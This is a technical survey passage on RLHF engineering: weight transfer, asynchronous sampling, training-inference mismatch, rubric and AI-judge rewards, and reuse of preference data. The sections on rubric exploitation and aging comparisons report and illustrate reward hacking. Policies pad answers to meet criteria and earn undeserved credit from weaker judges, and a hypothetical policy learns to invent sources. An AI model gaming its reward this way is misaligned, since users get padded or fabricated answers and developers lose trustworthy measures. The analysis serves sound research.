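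Copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter policy from training to sampling moves 140 GB at every step. Sheng and colleagues cite reports that this takes up to 36.4% of the step's time when sampling and training run on separate GPUs. Hu, Wu and colleagues measured 112 of 4,489 seconds, or 2.5%, for a policy of that size. The share presumably depends on how much sampling and training the system does between transfers, so neither figure can be safely applied to another project.

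Programs on separate GPUs usually send weights through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Programs that share a GPU can pass data through its memory. The vLLM project, which develops OpenRLHF's sampling engine, covers both methods in its guide to OpenRLHF. A team that trains only adapters has much less data to transfer. Hugging Face estimates that the adapters for a typical model of about 7 billion parameters take up about 50 megabytes, which can be transferred in under a millisecond.

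### Sampling and training at the same time

In synchronous training, sampling stops while the policy trains, and training can't start until the last answer in the batch is finished. Asynchronous training runs both at once on separate GPUs. While the trainer works on one batch, the sampling engine generates the next with slightly older weights. A longer queue of finished batches keeps both sets of GPUs busier, but the policy then trains on rollouts from older weights.

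It's unclear how many developers train asynchronously. Hugging Face calls asynchronous training the dominant approach at scale, while *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale training as still synchronous. Hugging Face surveyed 16 open libraries that it chose because they were built for asynchronous training, so its survey can't show how many teams use them. Hugging Face's own library, TRL, was still synchronous at the time.

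Developers can limit the harm from old rollouts in several ways. The code can throw away rollouts past a certain age, which wastes the time spent on them, or it can cap the length of the queue. It can also keep old rollouts and weight them by their probability under the current policy, though this makes the updates noisier.

New weights can also arrive while the engine is still generating an answer. PipelineRL, a library from ServiceNow, swaps the weights between two tokens, so an answer can start on the old weights and end on the new ones. SkyRL stops the answer, saves the part already generated, and resumes from there. In DORA, every answer finishes on the weights it started with. The system keeps several sets of weights on different GPUs, and as the old answers finish, it gives the freed GPUs to the newest weights. Hu, Liu and colleagues found that over 100 steps, rewards under DORA rose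 about as fast as in synchronous training, though somewhat more slowly when they allowed older rollouts.

*ReFlow* (2026) points out that training and sampling still wait for each other in existing asynchronous systems, and that the best division of GPUs between the two shifts during a run.

### When the two engines disagree

Even with identical weights, the sampling engine and the training code can give the same token different probabilities because they round numbers at different points in the calculation. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) gives the example of vLLM combining some matrix multiplications that Hugging Face's code may do separately. Some sampling engines also use less precise numbers to save memory and time.

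Tiny differences can add up over a long answer. If the training code gave every token a probability 0.1% lower than the sampling engine did, its probability for a 1,000-token answer would be 37% of the engine's. In practice, the training code's probabilities are higher for some tokens and lower for others, so the differences partly cancel.

Because of the mismatch, a rollout is never quite on-policy, even in synchronous training. The code samples answers from one distribution but computes updates as if they came from another, which biases the updates and can make training collapse. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) adds that the problem lasts beyond training, because the code optimises the policy as the training program runs it, but users get the policy as a sampling engine runs it.

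One remedy is to correct the updates by weighting each token. The code records the probability the sampling engine gave the token, recomputes it in the training program with the same model weights, and uses the ratio of the two as the token's weight. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this ratio from PPO's ρ, which compares the training program's probabilities before and after an update. Code that mixes up the two ratios will count rounding differences as learning. Developers usually cap the token weights so that a few tokens with extreme ratios don't dominate the update, as *FP8-RL* (2026) describes.

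This fixes the bias but not the difference that users get. Making the two programs give the same results fixes both. One approach is to use FP16 instead of BF16 in both programs. Both are 16-bit number formats, but FP16 keeps more digits, which makes the gap much smaller. Another is to rewrite the low-level code so that both programs do the same calculations in the same order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that this eliminated the gap for an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, and that rewards then rose faster. But sampling can become slower, since engines order their calculations for speed.

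### Measured speed-ups

Sheng and colleagues released HybridFlow's code as veRL, which by March 2026 had more GitHub stars than any other library in Hugging Face's survey. Hu, Wu and colleagues later compared their own framework with veRL in *OpenRLHF* (2025). In every row of the table, a system's own developers ran the test.

| System | Baseline | Models and hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
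| HybridFlow, 2024 | DeepSpeed-Chat | Llama, 7–70 billion parameters, up to 128 A100s | 3.67× on average, 7.84× at most |
| HybridFlow, 2024 | OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | Same | 3.25× on average, 5.93× at most |
| HybridFlow, 2024 | NeMo-Aligner | Same | 12.52× on average, 20.57× at most |
| OpenRLHF, 2024 | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned | Llama 2, 7–70 billion, 16 or 32 A800s | 1.8× to 2.5× |
| OpenRLHF, 2025 | veRL 0.4.0 | Qwen models, 1.5–14 billion, 8 H200s | 1.15× to 1.39×, recalculated |
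| DORA, 2026 | Synchronous training | Qwen2.5, 32 billion, 64 H800s | 1.65× |
| DORA, 2026 | Synchronous training | Same model, 128 H800s | 2.12× |

In their 2025 paper, Hu, Wu and colleagues state average speed-ups of 1.22×, 1.42× and 1.68× for their three model sizes, but the speed-ups recalculated from the paper's step times are 1.15×, 1.18× and 1.39×. They also claim their code is 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. The DeepSpeed-Chat time, 855.09 seconds, is identical to the one in their 2024 paper, so they probably compared new code with an old measurement.

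HybridFlow beat an early release of OpenRLHF, but a later OpenRLHF beat a later veRL, so it makes sense to rerun such a comparison with current releases before choosing. The largest figure in the table is mostly due to NeMo-Aligner's sampling code having no cache of intermediate results.

DORA's advantage also depends on how badly the baseline scales. Going from 64 to 128 GPUs raised DORA's throughput by 46% but raised that of synchronous training by only about 14%. DORA was only 1.11 to 1.17 times as fast as a system that pauses long answers and resumes them with new weights. Hu, Liu and colleagues built all the baselines in Meituan's own framework and left a comparison with veRL to future work. Meituan reports speed-ups of two to four times over synchronous training for a model of about 500 billion parameters.

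*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a comparison by users, in which veRL processed 2.0 to 2.5 times as many tokens per GPU per second as TRL on a 7-billion-parameter model. TRL may still be the better choice for small experiments, where an engineer's time costs more than the GPUs.

### How old a rollout can be

Because sampling takes so long, teams want more updates from each round. Tian and colleagues tested how old rollouts can be when they are used for training. Standard GRPO code makes about four updates before it samples again, while their method, Mu-GRPO, makes 1,024. Both ran for 4,096 updates on 32 prompts each, so standard GRPO sampled 1,024 times in small batches and Mu-GRPO sampled four times in very large ones. Both used the same total number of rollouts and went through each one once. Mu-GRPO saved time by running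 the sampling engine in long, efficient stretches with all the memory available, and by moving the weights only four times.

With standard GRPO, a delay that long reduced accuracy on all five models. Under the usual probability-ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the objective excluded more and more tokens as the policy moved away from the model that had generated them. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 made the policy learn quickly at first and then collapse.

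The Mu-GRPO paper traces the collapse to answers with negative advantages. After many updates against such an answer, the policy may give one of its early tokens almost no probability, yet the code keeps adjusting the later tokens, which the policy would now hardly ever reach. Mu-GRPO therefore drops the whole answer once the probability of any token in it falls below about a ten-thousandth of what it was when the token was sampled.

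The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and the hours that each run took on four H200 GPUs.

| Model | Standard GRPO | GRPO with old rollouts | Mu-GRPO | Hours, standard | Hours, Mu-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
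| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

Mu-GRPO was on average 1.53 times as fast as standard GRPO. The biggest saving, on Qwen3 8B, came with a loss of 2.1 points. Tian and colleagues also report a speed-up of 2.2 times on the DeepSeek model, but that is based on the time Mu-GRPO took to reach standard GRPO's accuracy. The whole run was only 1.2 times as fast.

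Sampling too rarely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 45.7% when all 4,096 updates used answers from the starting model, compared with 48.0% when it sampled four times. Even so, the model seems to learn most of what it otherwise would from very old rollouts, at least for problems with a checkable answer.

That result may not hold for RLHF, because a reward model has more flaws to exploit than a checking program. With only four rounds of sampling, the policy could learn to exploit a flaw for 1,000 updates before anyone saw the resulting answers. The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, and no test involved human preferences.

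### Moving the code to a new base model or a new task

The formulas for advantages, clipping and the KL penalty work with any language model, and so does the code that schedules the work and stores rollouts. A team can therefore reuse nearly all of its code for a new version of the same base model. For a new generation of model, most of the work is getting the sampling and training engines to run it and give consistent results. Each engine needs its own implementation of the new architecture, and the code between them has to match up the names and shapes of the weights. The team also has to measure the gap between the engines' probabilities again, because the new calculations may round differently.

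Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts, often cause problems. Efficient training places different experts on different GPUs, but according to Hugging Face, most asynchronous libraries didn't support this in March 2026. Open Instruct, for example, could load such a model but had to gather every expert for every pass, which wastes the design's main advantage. The sampling and training engines may also route the same token to different experts, so some teams record the sampling engine's routing and reuse it in training.

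Training software can make changing base models easier or harder. DeepSpeed, which OpenRLHF uses, works directly with models in Hugging Face's format. Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training very large models, handles mixture-of-experts models well, but several libraries built on it have to convert the model first. A team that expects to change base models often might prefer software like DeepSpeed until it needs Megatron for very large or mixture-of-experts models.

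Adapting the code to other kinds of reinforcement learning takes less work. For verifiable rewards, a team replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. HybridFlow treats both as functions that take answers and return scores, so the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Tian and colleagues built Mu-GRPO on veRL this way, and used it to train models on programming problems too. The same code can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which scores the small model's answers.

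Training agents that use tools requires more new code. These agents run programs or search the web in the middle of a rollout, so the team has to build environments for them and handle tools that fail or respond slowly. A slow tool call can hold up a whole batch, which makes asynchronous sampling more useful for agents than for ordinary chat.

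## AI feedback and written rubrics as substitutes for human comparisons

Reinforcement learning code needs only a number for each rollout, which doesn't have to come from a reward model trained on people's choices. A language model can compare the answers instead, people can write criteria for a model to apply, or a program can check whether an answer is right. All three methods reduce the number of human comparisons but still require some human work.

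### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Early RLHF projects depended on people for feedback because no model could give it reliably. As Lambert recounts in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, this changed quickly once models improved, since synthetic data is far cheaper and easier to revise than human data.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the earliest large-scale example, according to Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book. Researchers wrote a list of principles, and a model revised its own answers to fit them. The revised answers became examples for SFT. The model then used the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices became comparisons for a reward model. These choices covered only harmlessness, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

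In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI and human labels in *RLAIF*, which stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those from an SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The paper estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, but this was for short texts, so the saving may be different for long conversations like the ones Meta collected for Llama 2.

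### What people still do and what the software has to do

Some entries in this table are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | People | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model compares answers | Write judging instructions; label a test sample; look into disagreements | Endpoint for the judging model; code that shuffles the answers, reads the verdict and combines repeated votes | Comparisons for a reward model or DPO |
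| A model applies principles or a rubric | Write criteria and weights, or reference answers; check the judge's marks | Store that links prompts to criteria; an endpoint fast enough to grade every rollout; code that adds up the marks | A score for each rollout |
| A program checks the answer | Write problems, correct answers and tests | Code that finds the final answer; a sealed environment for running programs | Usually pass or fail |

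A developer pays for a human comparison once, but rubric grading means paying for a judge model to score every rollout. Suppose a team uses 31,000 prompts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and samples 16 answers to each. For every answer, the judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500. At the prices in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), grading would cost about $300 with GPT-4o-mini and $6,700 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both costs are small compared with a $500,000 labelling contract, but the difference adds up over many experiments, so teams often use the weaker judge.

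Programs are even cheaper when there is a correct answer to check, and they can also produce comparisons. In an example from Lambert, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then for one without that rule. The two poems form a pair for the first prompt, with the one that follows the rule marked as better.

Developers can combine rubrics with checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which using checkers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions gave better results than using either alone.

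### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI labelling. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Human annotators verified some of them, and language models labelled the rest. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each pair it got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar unchecked pairs and had language models label those next. For each judgement, the researchers gave the models similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

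The second stage used no human labour. If the reward model's preference matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay unchanged. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

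To find out what the human work contributed, the researchers repeated part of the first round with different kinds of checking. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the new pairs, compared with 2.3 points with human filtering. Language models did 0.9 points better when given human-labelled examples.

The human advantage depended on the information and tools annotators had. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the datasets they labelled already differed by up to 0.6 points. With model-written notes on what a good answer needed, the gain was 1.1 points. It reached 3.2 when annotators could also use search engines and chatbots and have code run. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from careful checking rather than human taste. A stronger AI judge with the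 same tools might do some of that checking, but the experiment didn't test one.

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without preference labels from people or models. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and trained the model to score each passage's real continuation above continuations taken from other passages. Training on 11 million tokens raised accuracy on Malik and colleagues' test by up to 7.7 points. That is the highest gain at any point in training, so it may overstate the gain for a developer who chooses a stopping point in advance.

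### A rubric applied to two answers

Take the InstructGPT career prompt again, which asks for five ideas. A developer might write five criteria for it and give each a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the code calculates

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅c₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is its mark. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The criteria, weights and answers below are invented.

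| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives exactly five ideas | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Every idea is something the person could start this month | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses why enthusiasm might have faded | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests talking to a colleague or mentor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't recommend resigning without mentioning money | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

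The policy can raise answer A's score to 1.0 by adding "People often lose enthusiasm because of boredom, stress or a lack of recognition." The sentence meets the third criterion but gives this person no real help. It would receive the same credit on any similar prompt, and no criterion penalises padding.

A rubric can also reward a mistake if the wording of a criterion does not match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues include "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, which they say are worded so that a good answer meets them. However, one published example reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. Their weighted-sum version gives a pitfall criterion a weight of +0.9 when it is met, so applying this wording literally would reward an answer for omitting the risks. In one of their tests, removing all the pitfall criteria made no difference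 to the trained model's score.

### A controlled test of rubric rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. During training with GRPO, they sampled 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the versions with rubrics, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, which had worked better than adding up the criteria's weights.

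| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points to the judge's plain rating, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The 1.1-point gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is too small to favour either, because a similar set-up with model-written rubrics scored 37.2% in another test in the paper.

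HealthBench probably favours rubric training somewhat, because it also grades by rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. But rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms.

In *EvoRubric* (2026), expert-written rubrics outscored model-written ones on HealthBench, 41.8 to 38.9. Gunjal and colleagues' model may have matched people because it could draw on reference answers, which already contained much of the expertise.

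### How policies exploit criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how often policies earn credit they don't deserve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models then graded the same answers by the same criteria. Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three leading models rejected.

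With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In about a third of the undeserved credits, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one. In another fifth, the answer was on the right general topic but didn't meet the criterion.

A better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. After a policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three leading models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding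 errors or unwanted content. Although people writing a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, they can't foresee every way it might go wrong.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science rubrics and scored it on a separate test with a stronger judge than the one used in training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% around update 200, then fell to about 46% by update 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. Leaving out a random half of each rubric's criteria at every update made the policy's shortcuts less reliable, and the stronger judge's final score was about 53%. Stopping at the peak would have worked better, but a team needs a trustworthy judge to know when the peak has passed.

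### Whether rubrics and checkers last longer than comparisons

A comparison records a choice between two particular answers, so it may become less useful when a new model writes differently. A rubric describes what a prompt requires, and a checker tests whether an answer is correct, so in principle both apply to any model's answers.

RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics, gives this argument some support. Mahmoud and colleagues used its rubrics with Qwen2.5 models, and Yang and colleagues used them with Qwen3, a later generation. Quality improved in both cases before over-optimization set in, but neither paper compared these rubrics with new ones written for the model being trained.

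Some rubrics depend on a model's answers. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts. GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric for each prompt after reading scripts that Qwen had produced before this training, so the criteria partly reflected Qwen's initial weaknesses.

A rubric can also become too easy. Since GRPO compares answers within a group, a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training. Tian, Xu and colleagues replaced such criteria during training. On a 100-point scale, the untrained model's scripts scored 63.7. Fixed rubrics raised this to 72.0, and replacing the easy criteria raised it to 75.8. Fixed rubrics accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and graded the scripts, but people also preferred the results in blind comparisons.

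New criteria aimed at flaws in the current scripts gained 3.8 points over fixed rubrics, while criteria that rewarded additional strengths gained 2.0. Two other methods of updating rubrics did slightly worse than leaving them unchanged. These results complicate the argument in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) that evaluators should change along with the policy, since the wrong changes can discard criteria that still work.

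The same problem affects programs that check answers. If a policy solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the policy will learn nothing from that group. The checker still works, but the team needs harder problems.

Old rubrics and tests can therefore remain correct after they have stopped improving a policy. They may become useful again with a new base model, because the new policy may fail criteria that the old one had learned to meet. None of these studies trained a later model on old comparisons and, separately, on old rubrics, which would be the direct test.

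### The case for keeping human judgement

Manning's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent but more biased. Extra labels can reduce noise but not a shared bias, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in chatbot judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if such a judge supplies the reward, the policy learns to satisfy its biases too.

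Some tasks may also be beyond any available judge. A developer training the strongest model in a field has no stronger model to grade it. A detailed rubric can help by supplying knowledge the judge may lack. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours. The judge only has to find that dose in the answer, but somebody has to know the right dose first, which is one reason vendors recruit specialists.

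Defenders of AI feedback reply that people aren't a reliable standard either. InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another, and the Skywork annotators added little without tools. Fan and colleagues argue that, as models improve, people will be unable to judge some of their behaviour reliably. Leading models already seem about as dependable as people at marking explicit criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

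This reply is strongest for routine marking. It is weaker for choosing the criteria, because the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study could apply a rubric well and still favour worse answers. A developer with a limited budget might therefore get more from paying people to write reference answers, revise criteria and label test sets than from buying more ordinary comparisons.

Leading developers don't publish how much of their preference data comes from humans and how much from AI, and Lambert writes that the balance in the latest models is unknown. He says that, apart from comparisons, developers now use human data mainly for writing prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

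## Reusing preference data for later models

A developer that has bought human comparisons for one model can reuse them to train the next, but they may fit the newer model's answers less well.

### Why comparisons age

In this invented example, an older model wrote the first pair of answers to the earlier career prompt, and a newer model wrote the second pair.

| | First answer | Second answer | Labeler prefers |
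|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Five short, usable ideas | Three ideas, then stops | The five ideas |
| Newer model | Five detailed ideas, backed by a survey of 4,000 workers that never took place | Five detailed ideas, no survey | The answer without the survey |

From thousands of pairs like the first, a reward model can learn that labelers prefer complete, detailed answers. That rule works for the older model, whose usual fault is leaving things out. The newer model's two answers are both complete, so the rule doesn't separate them, and it may even favor the one with the invented survey because the survey adds detail. Suppose the reward model scores that answer 2.1 and the other 1.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 55% chance that a labeler would prefer the answer with the invented survey. Reinforcement learning could amplify that small error until the model regularly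 invents such details.

DPO has a different problem because it trains directly on the stored answers. The first pair trains the policy to favour five short ideas over three, but the newer model would hardly ever write either answer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only the better of those shown, and both can be wrong. An old preferred answer may also be worse than what the newer model already writes.

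Developers prefer on-policy comparisons, which rank answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert considers such data important but acknowledges that the need for them "is not well documented".

### What lasts longer

Prompts should stay useful for later models longer than comparisons do, because a prompt records what somebody wanted regardless of which model answers. This applies most to single questions, since the prompt in a longer conversation also contains an earlier model's replies.

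In their work on Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's conversations and, separately, on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a test on real users, the model trained on the newer prompts got 10.6% more usage per active user. One possible reason is that a policy imitates the style of earlier replies in the conversation. In another experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model read, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 updates, which they attribute to emojis in the conversation history.

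Example answers for SFT also stay useful fairly long. Lambert explains that developers use them to train a base model directly, so they don't have to match an earlier policy, and that imitation doesn't depend on a contrast between two answers. But example answers add little once a model writes as well as the people who supplied them. Touvron and colleagues (2023) found that the SFT model for Meta's Llama 2 often wrote answers as good as the labellers' own. Meta stopped at 27,540 examples and moved more of its labelling effort to comparisons. It had also set aside millions of public examples because a smaller set of better ones gave better results.

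Old examples can also harm a model that has already been through post-training. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) fine-tuned two such models on examples from another model's training data, that of Olmo 3. On English tests, one lost 0.1 points and the other 2.8. Most losses in other languages were larger, but the examples in those languages were machine translations, which may have added errors.

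Guidelines should last longest, since they describe what the developer wants from any answer. They go out of date when the developer changes its priorities or gives the model new abilities, such as making images.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic regularly refreshed its preference data while training an early assistant with 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three sets of comparisons, each from a better source of answers than the one before. The last column of the table shows how often the final reward model, trained on all three sets, matched labelers' choices on unseen pairs.

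| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The best of several answers, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

The team also collected 44,000 comparisons about harmful answers, nearly all with the starting model.

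Anthropic wanted the later preference datasets because its reward models became less reliable at high scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on the first model's answers has seen mostly low-scoring text. A policy trained to raise the score produces high-scoring answers, and labelers' comparisons of these help supply the missing data. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so Anthropic gave labelers several snapshots of its policies at once.

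The falling accuracy in the table suggests that the choices were getting harder. When both answers are good, they differ less, and a reward model has fewer examples from which to learn those differences. The last set was also the smallest, which may explain some of the fall.

The policies trained with all three sets beat earlier ones, but they also had more data and better settings. To compare the data more fairly, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another using an equal number drawn evenly from all three sets. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy.

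This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but newer answers may not explain the whole improvement. Bai and colleagues think their labelers probably got better during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate. The two policies were also trained on different prompts, because the prompts for reinforcement learning came mostly from the comparisons. A third of the better-performing mixture was old data, so the result doesn't support discarding old comparisons.

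### Llama 2's batches

Meta followed the same method on a larger scale. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, so the 1,418,091 comparisons average about 101,000 per stage. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes, though they give no figure for the decline. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of answers from its latest models. It often included answers from the previous version, so the same comparisons also showed whether the new version was better.

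Reward model accuracy kept rising as the weekly batches accumulated and had not levelled off when collection ended. As the models improved, labelers more often rated one answer only "negligibly better" than the other or said they were unsure, and the prompts seem to have become harder. Each new label may therefore have carried less information than an early one, even though the answers it compared were more relevant.

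Meta also reused public comparisons from Anthropic, OpenAI, Stack Exchange and others to start training its reward models while it collected its own data. These sets held about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta collected. Meta found that the public data did no harm, so it kept some in the final mixture, hoping that variety would make the reward model harder to exploit.

The public comparisons alone would probably have been a poor substitute. Touvron and colleagues tested a reward model from Open Assistant, an open project. It matched 67.7% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8% in Meta's, where guessing would score 50%. Meta's own helpfulness reward model matched 63.2% of Meta's labels. The Open Assistant model was much smaller, and Meta's labelers followed different guidelines, so the gap can't be due only to the age and source of the answers.

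Discarding old material also had a drawback. When Meta trained the third version of its policy only on the best answers sampled from the second, the new version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem, although the paper gives no figures. A reward model chose these answers, so the result is weaker evidence about whether to keep human comparisons.

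Meta has published less about later Llama models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found no information on how Meta used its preference data in follow-up work.

### Four batches from Meta's chat characters

The chat-character project measured how well old comparisons fit new answers. Nie and colleagues made 15 versions of their model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Their report dates the work from January 2024 to April 2025 in one place and to September 2025 in another. It calls the models "generations", but it describes them as fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 70B, which makes them versions in the sense used here. (Llama 3.1 came out only in July 2024, so the earliest versions may have had a different base.)

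After each release, Meta collected conversations with the new version and had labelers judge alternative answers. It added these judgments to its earlier comparisons and retrained the reward model on the combined data. The table shows how often each reward model matched labelers' choices on stored conversations. Each row gives the date of the newest batch in that reward model's training data, and each column gives the batch used for testing. All dates are in 2024.

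| Newest training batch | 23 Sept. | 18 Oct. | 18 Nov. | 29 Dec. | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

September's reward model beat guessing by 22.5 percentage points on its own batch but by only 6 to 8 points on the three later batches, a loss of about two-thirds or more of its advantage. Adding the December batch raised accuracy on that batch from 61.9% to 74.2%.

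The September reward model did no worse on the December batch than on the October batch. If the comparisons had gradually become outdated as the chat model changed, its accuracy should have kept falling. The batches may differ for other reasons, such as different labelers or topics. Training a reward model only on the December comparisons and testing it on the September ones would help separate these explanations. The table doesn't include this test because every reward model in it was also trained on the earlier batches.

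New data did no lasting damage to accuracy on old batches. Accuracy on September's comparisons ended 1.7 points higher than it began, so most of the rise from 65.2% to 74.6% on all data came from learning about batches that the first model had never seen. The old comparisons were compatible with the new ones, but it is unclear whether they also helped with new answers, because nobody trained a reward model on the newest batch alone. These figures therefore don't show how many fewer comparisons a developer could order next time if it kept its old data.

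Comparisons from live conversations carried over even less well. September's reward model matched 60.8% of choices in its own live batch but only 50.0% to 51.3% in the next three, which is about chance level. Training on all the batches raised accuracy over all the live data from 57.3% to 65.0%. The older comparisons may have been of so little use because each reply in a live conversation affects what the labeler types next, so a new version of the model changes the conversation as well as the final answers.

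The labelers judged how engaging the answers were, and what people find engaging in a fictional character may change faster than what they want from an explanation of a tax form. Changing the base model might also alter the answers more than a new fine-tune does, which would make old comparisons fit a new generation of models even less well.

### Stable guidelines and Llama 3.1's data

Nie and colleagues say their batches are compatible because they deliberately kept the guidelines consistent. They changed some questions to deal with new failures and abilities, but always asked whether an answer was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern.

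Consistency matters because the loss function fits the reward model to all the comparisons, old and new. Suppose a developer's guidelines change from favouring playful answers to favouring restrained ones. If three-quarters of the comparisons on similar prompts follow the old rule, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when playful answers score log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than restrained ones. The reward model would keep rewarding playfulness until the new comparisons outnumbered the old ones, so the developer may do better to drop or relabel the affected pairs.

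Meta also trained each version on some of the example answers and preference comparisons it had used to post-train Llama 3.1 itself. This data had little to do with playing characters. Meta included it to keep the model competent at ordinary tasks while using reinforcement learning to increase engagement.

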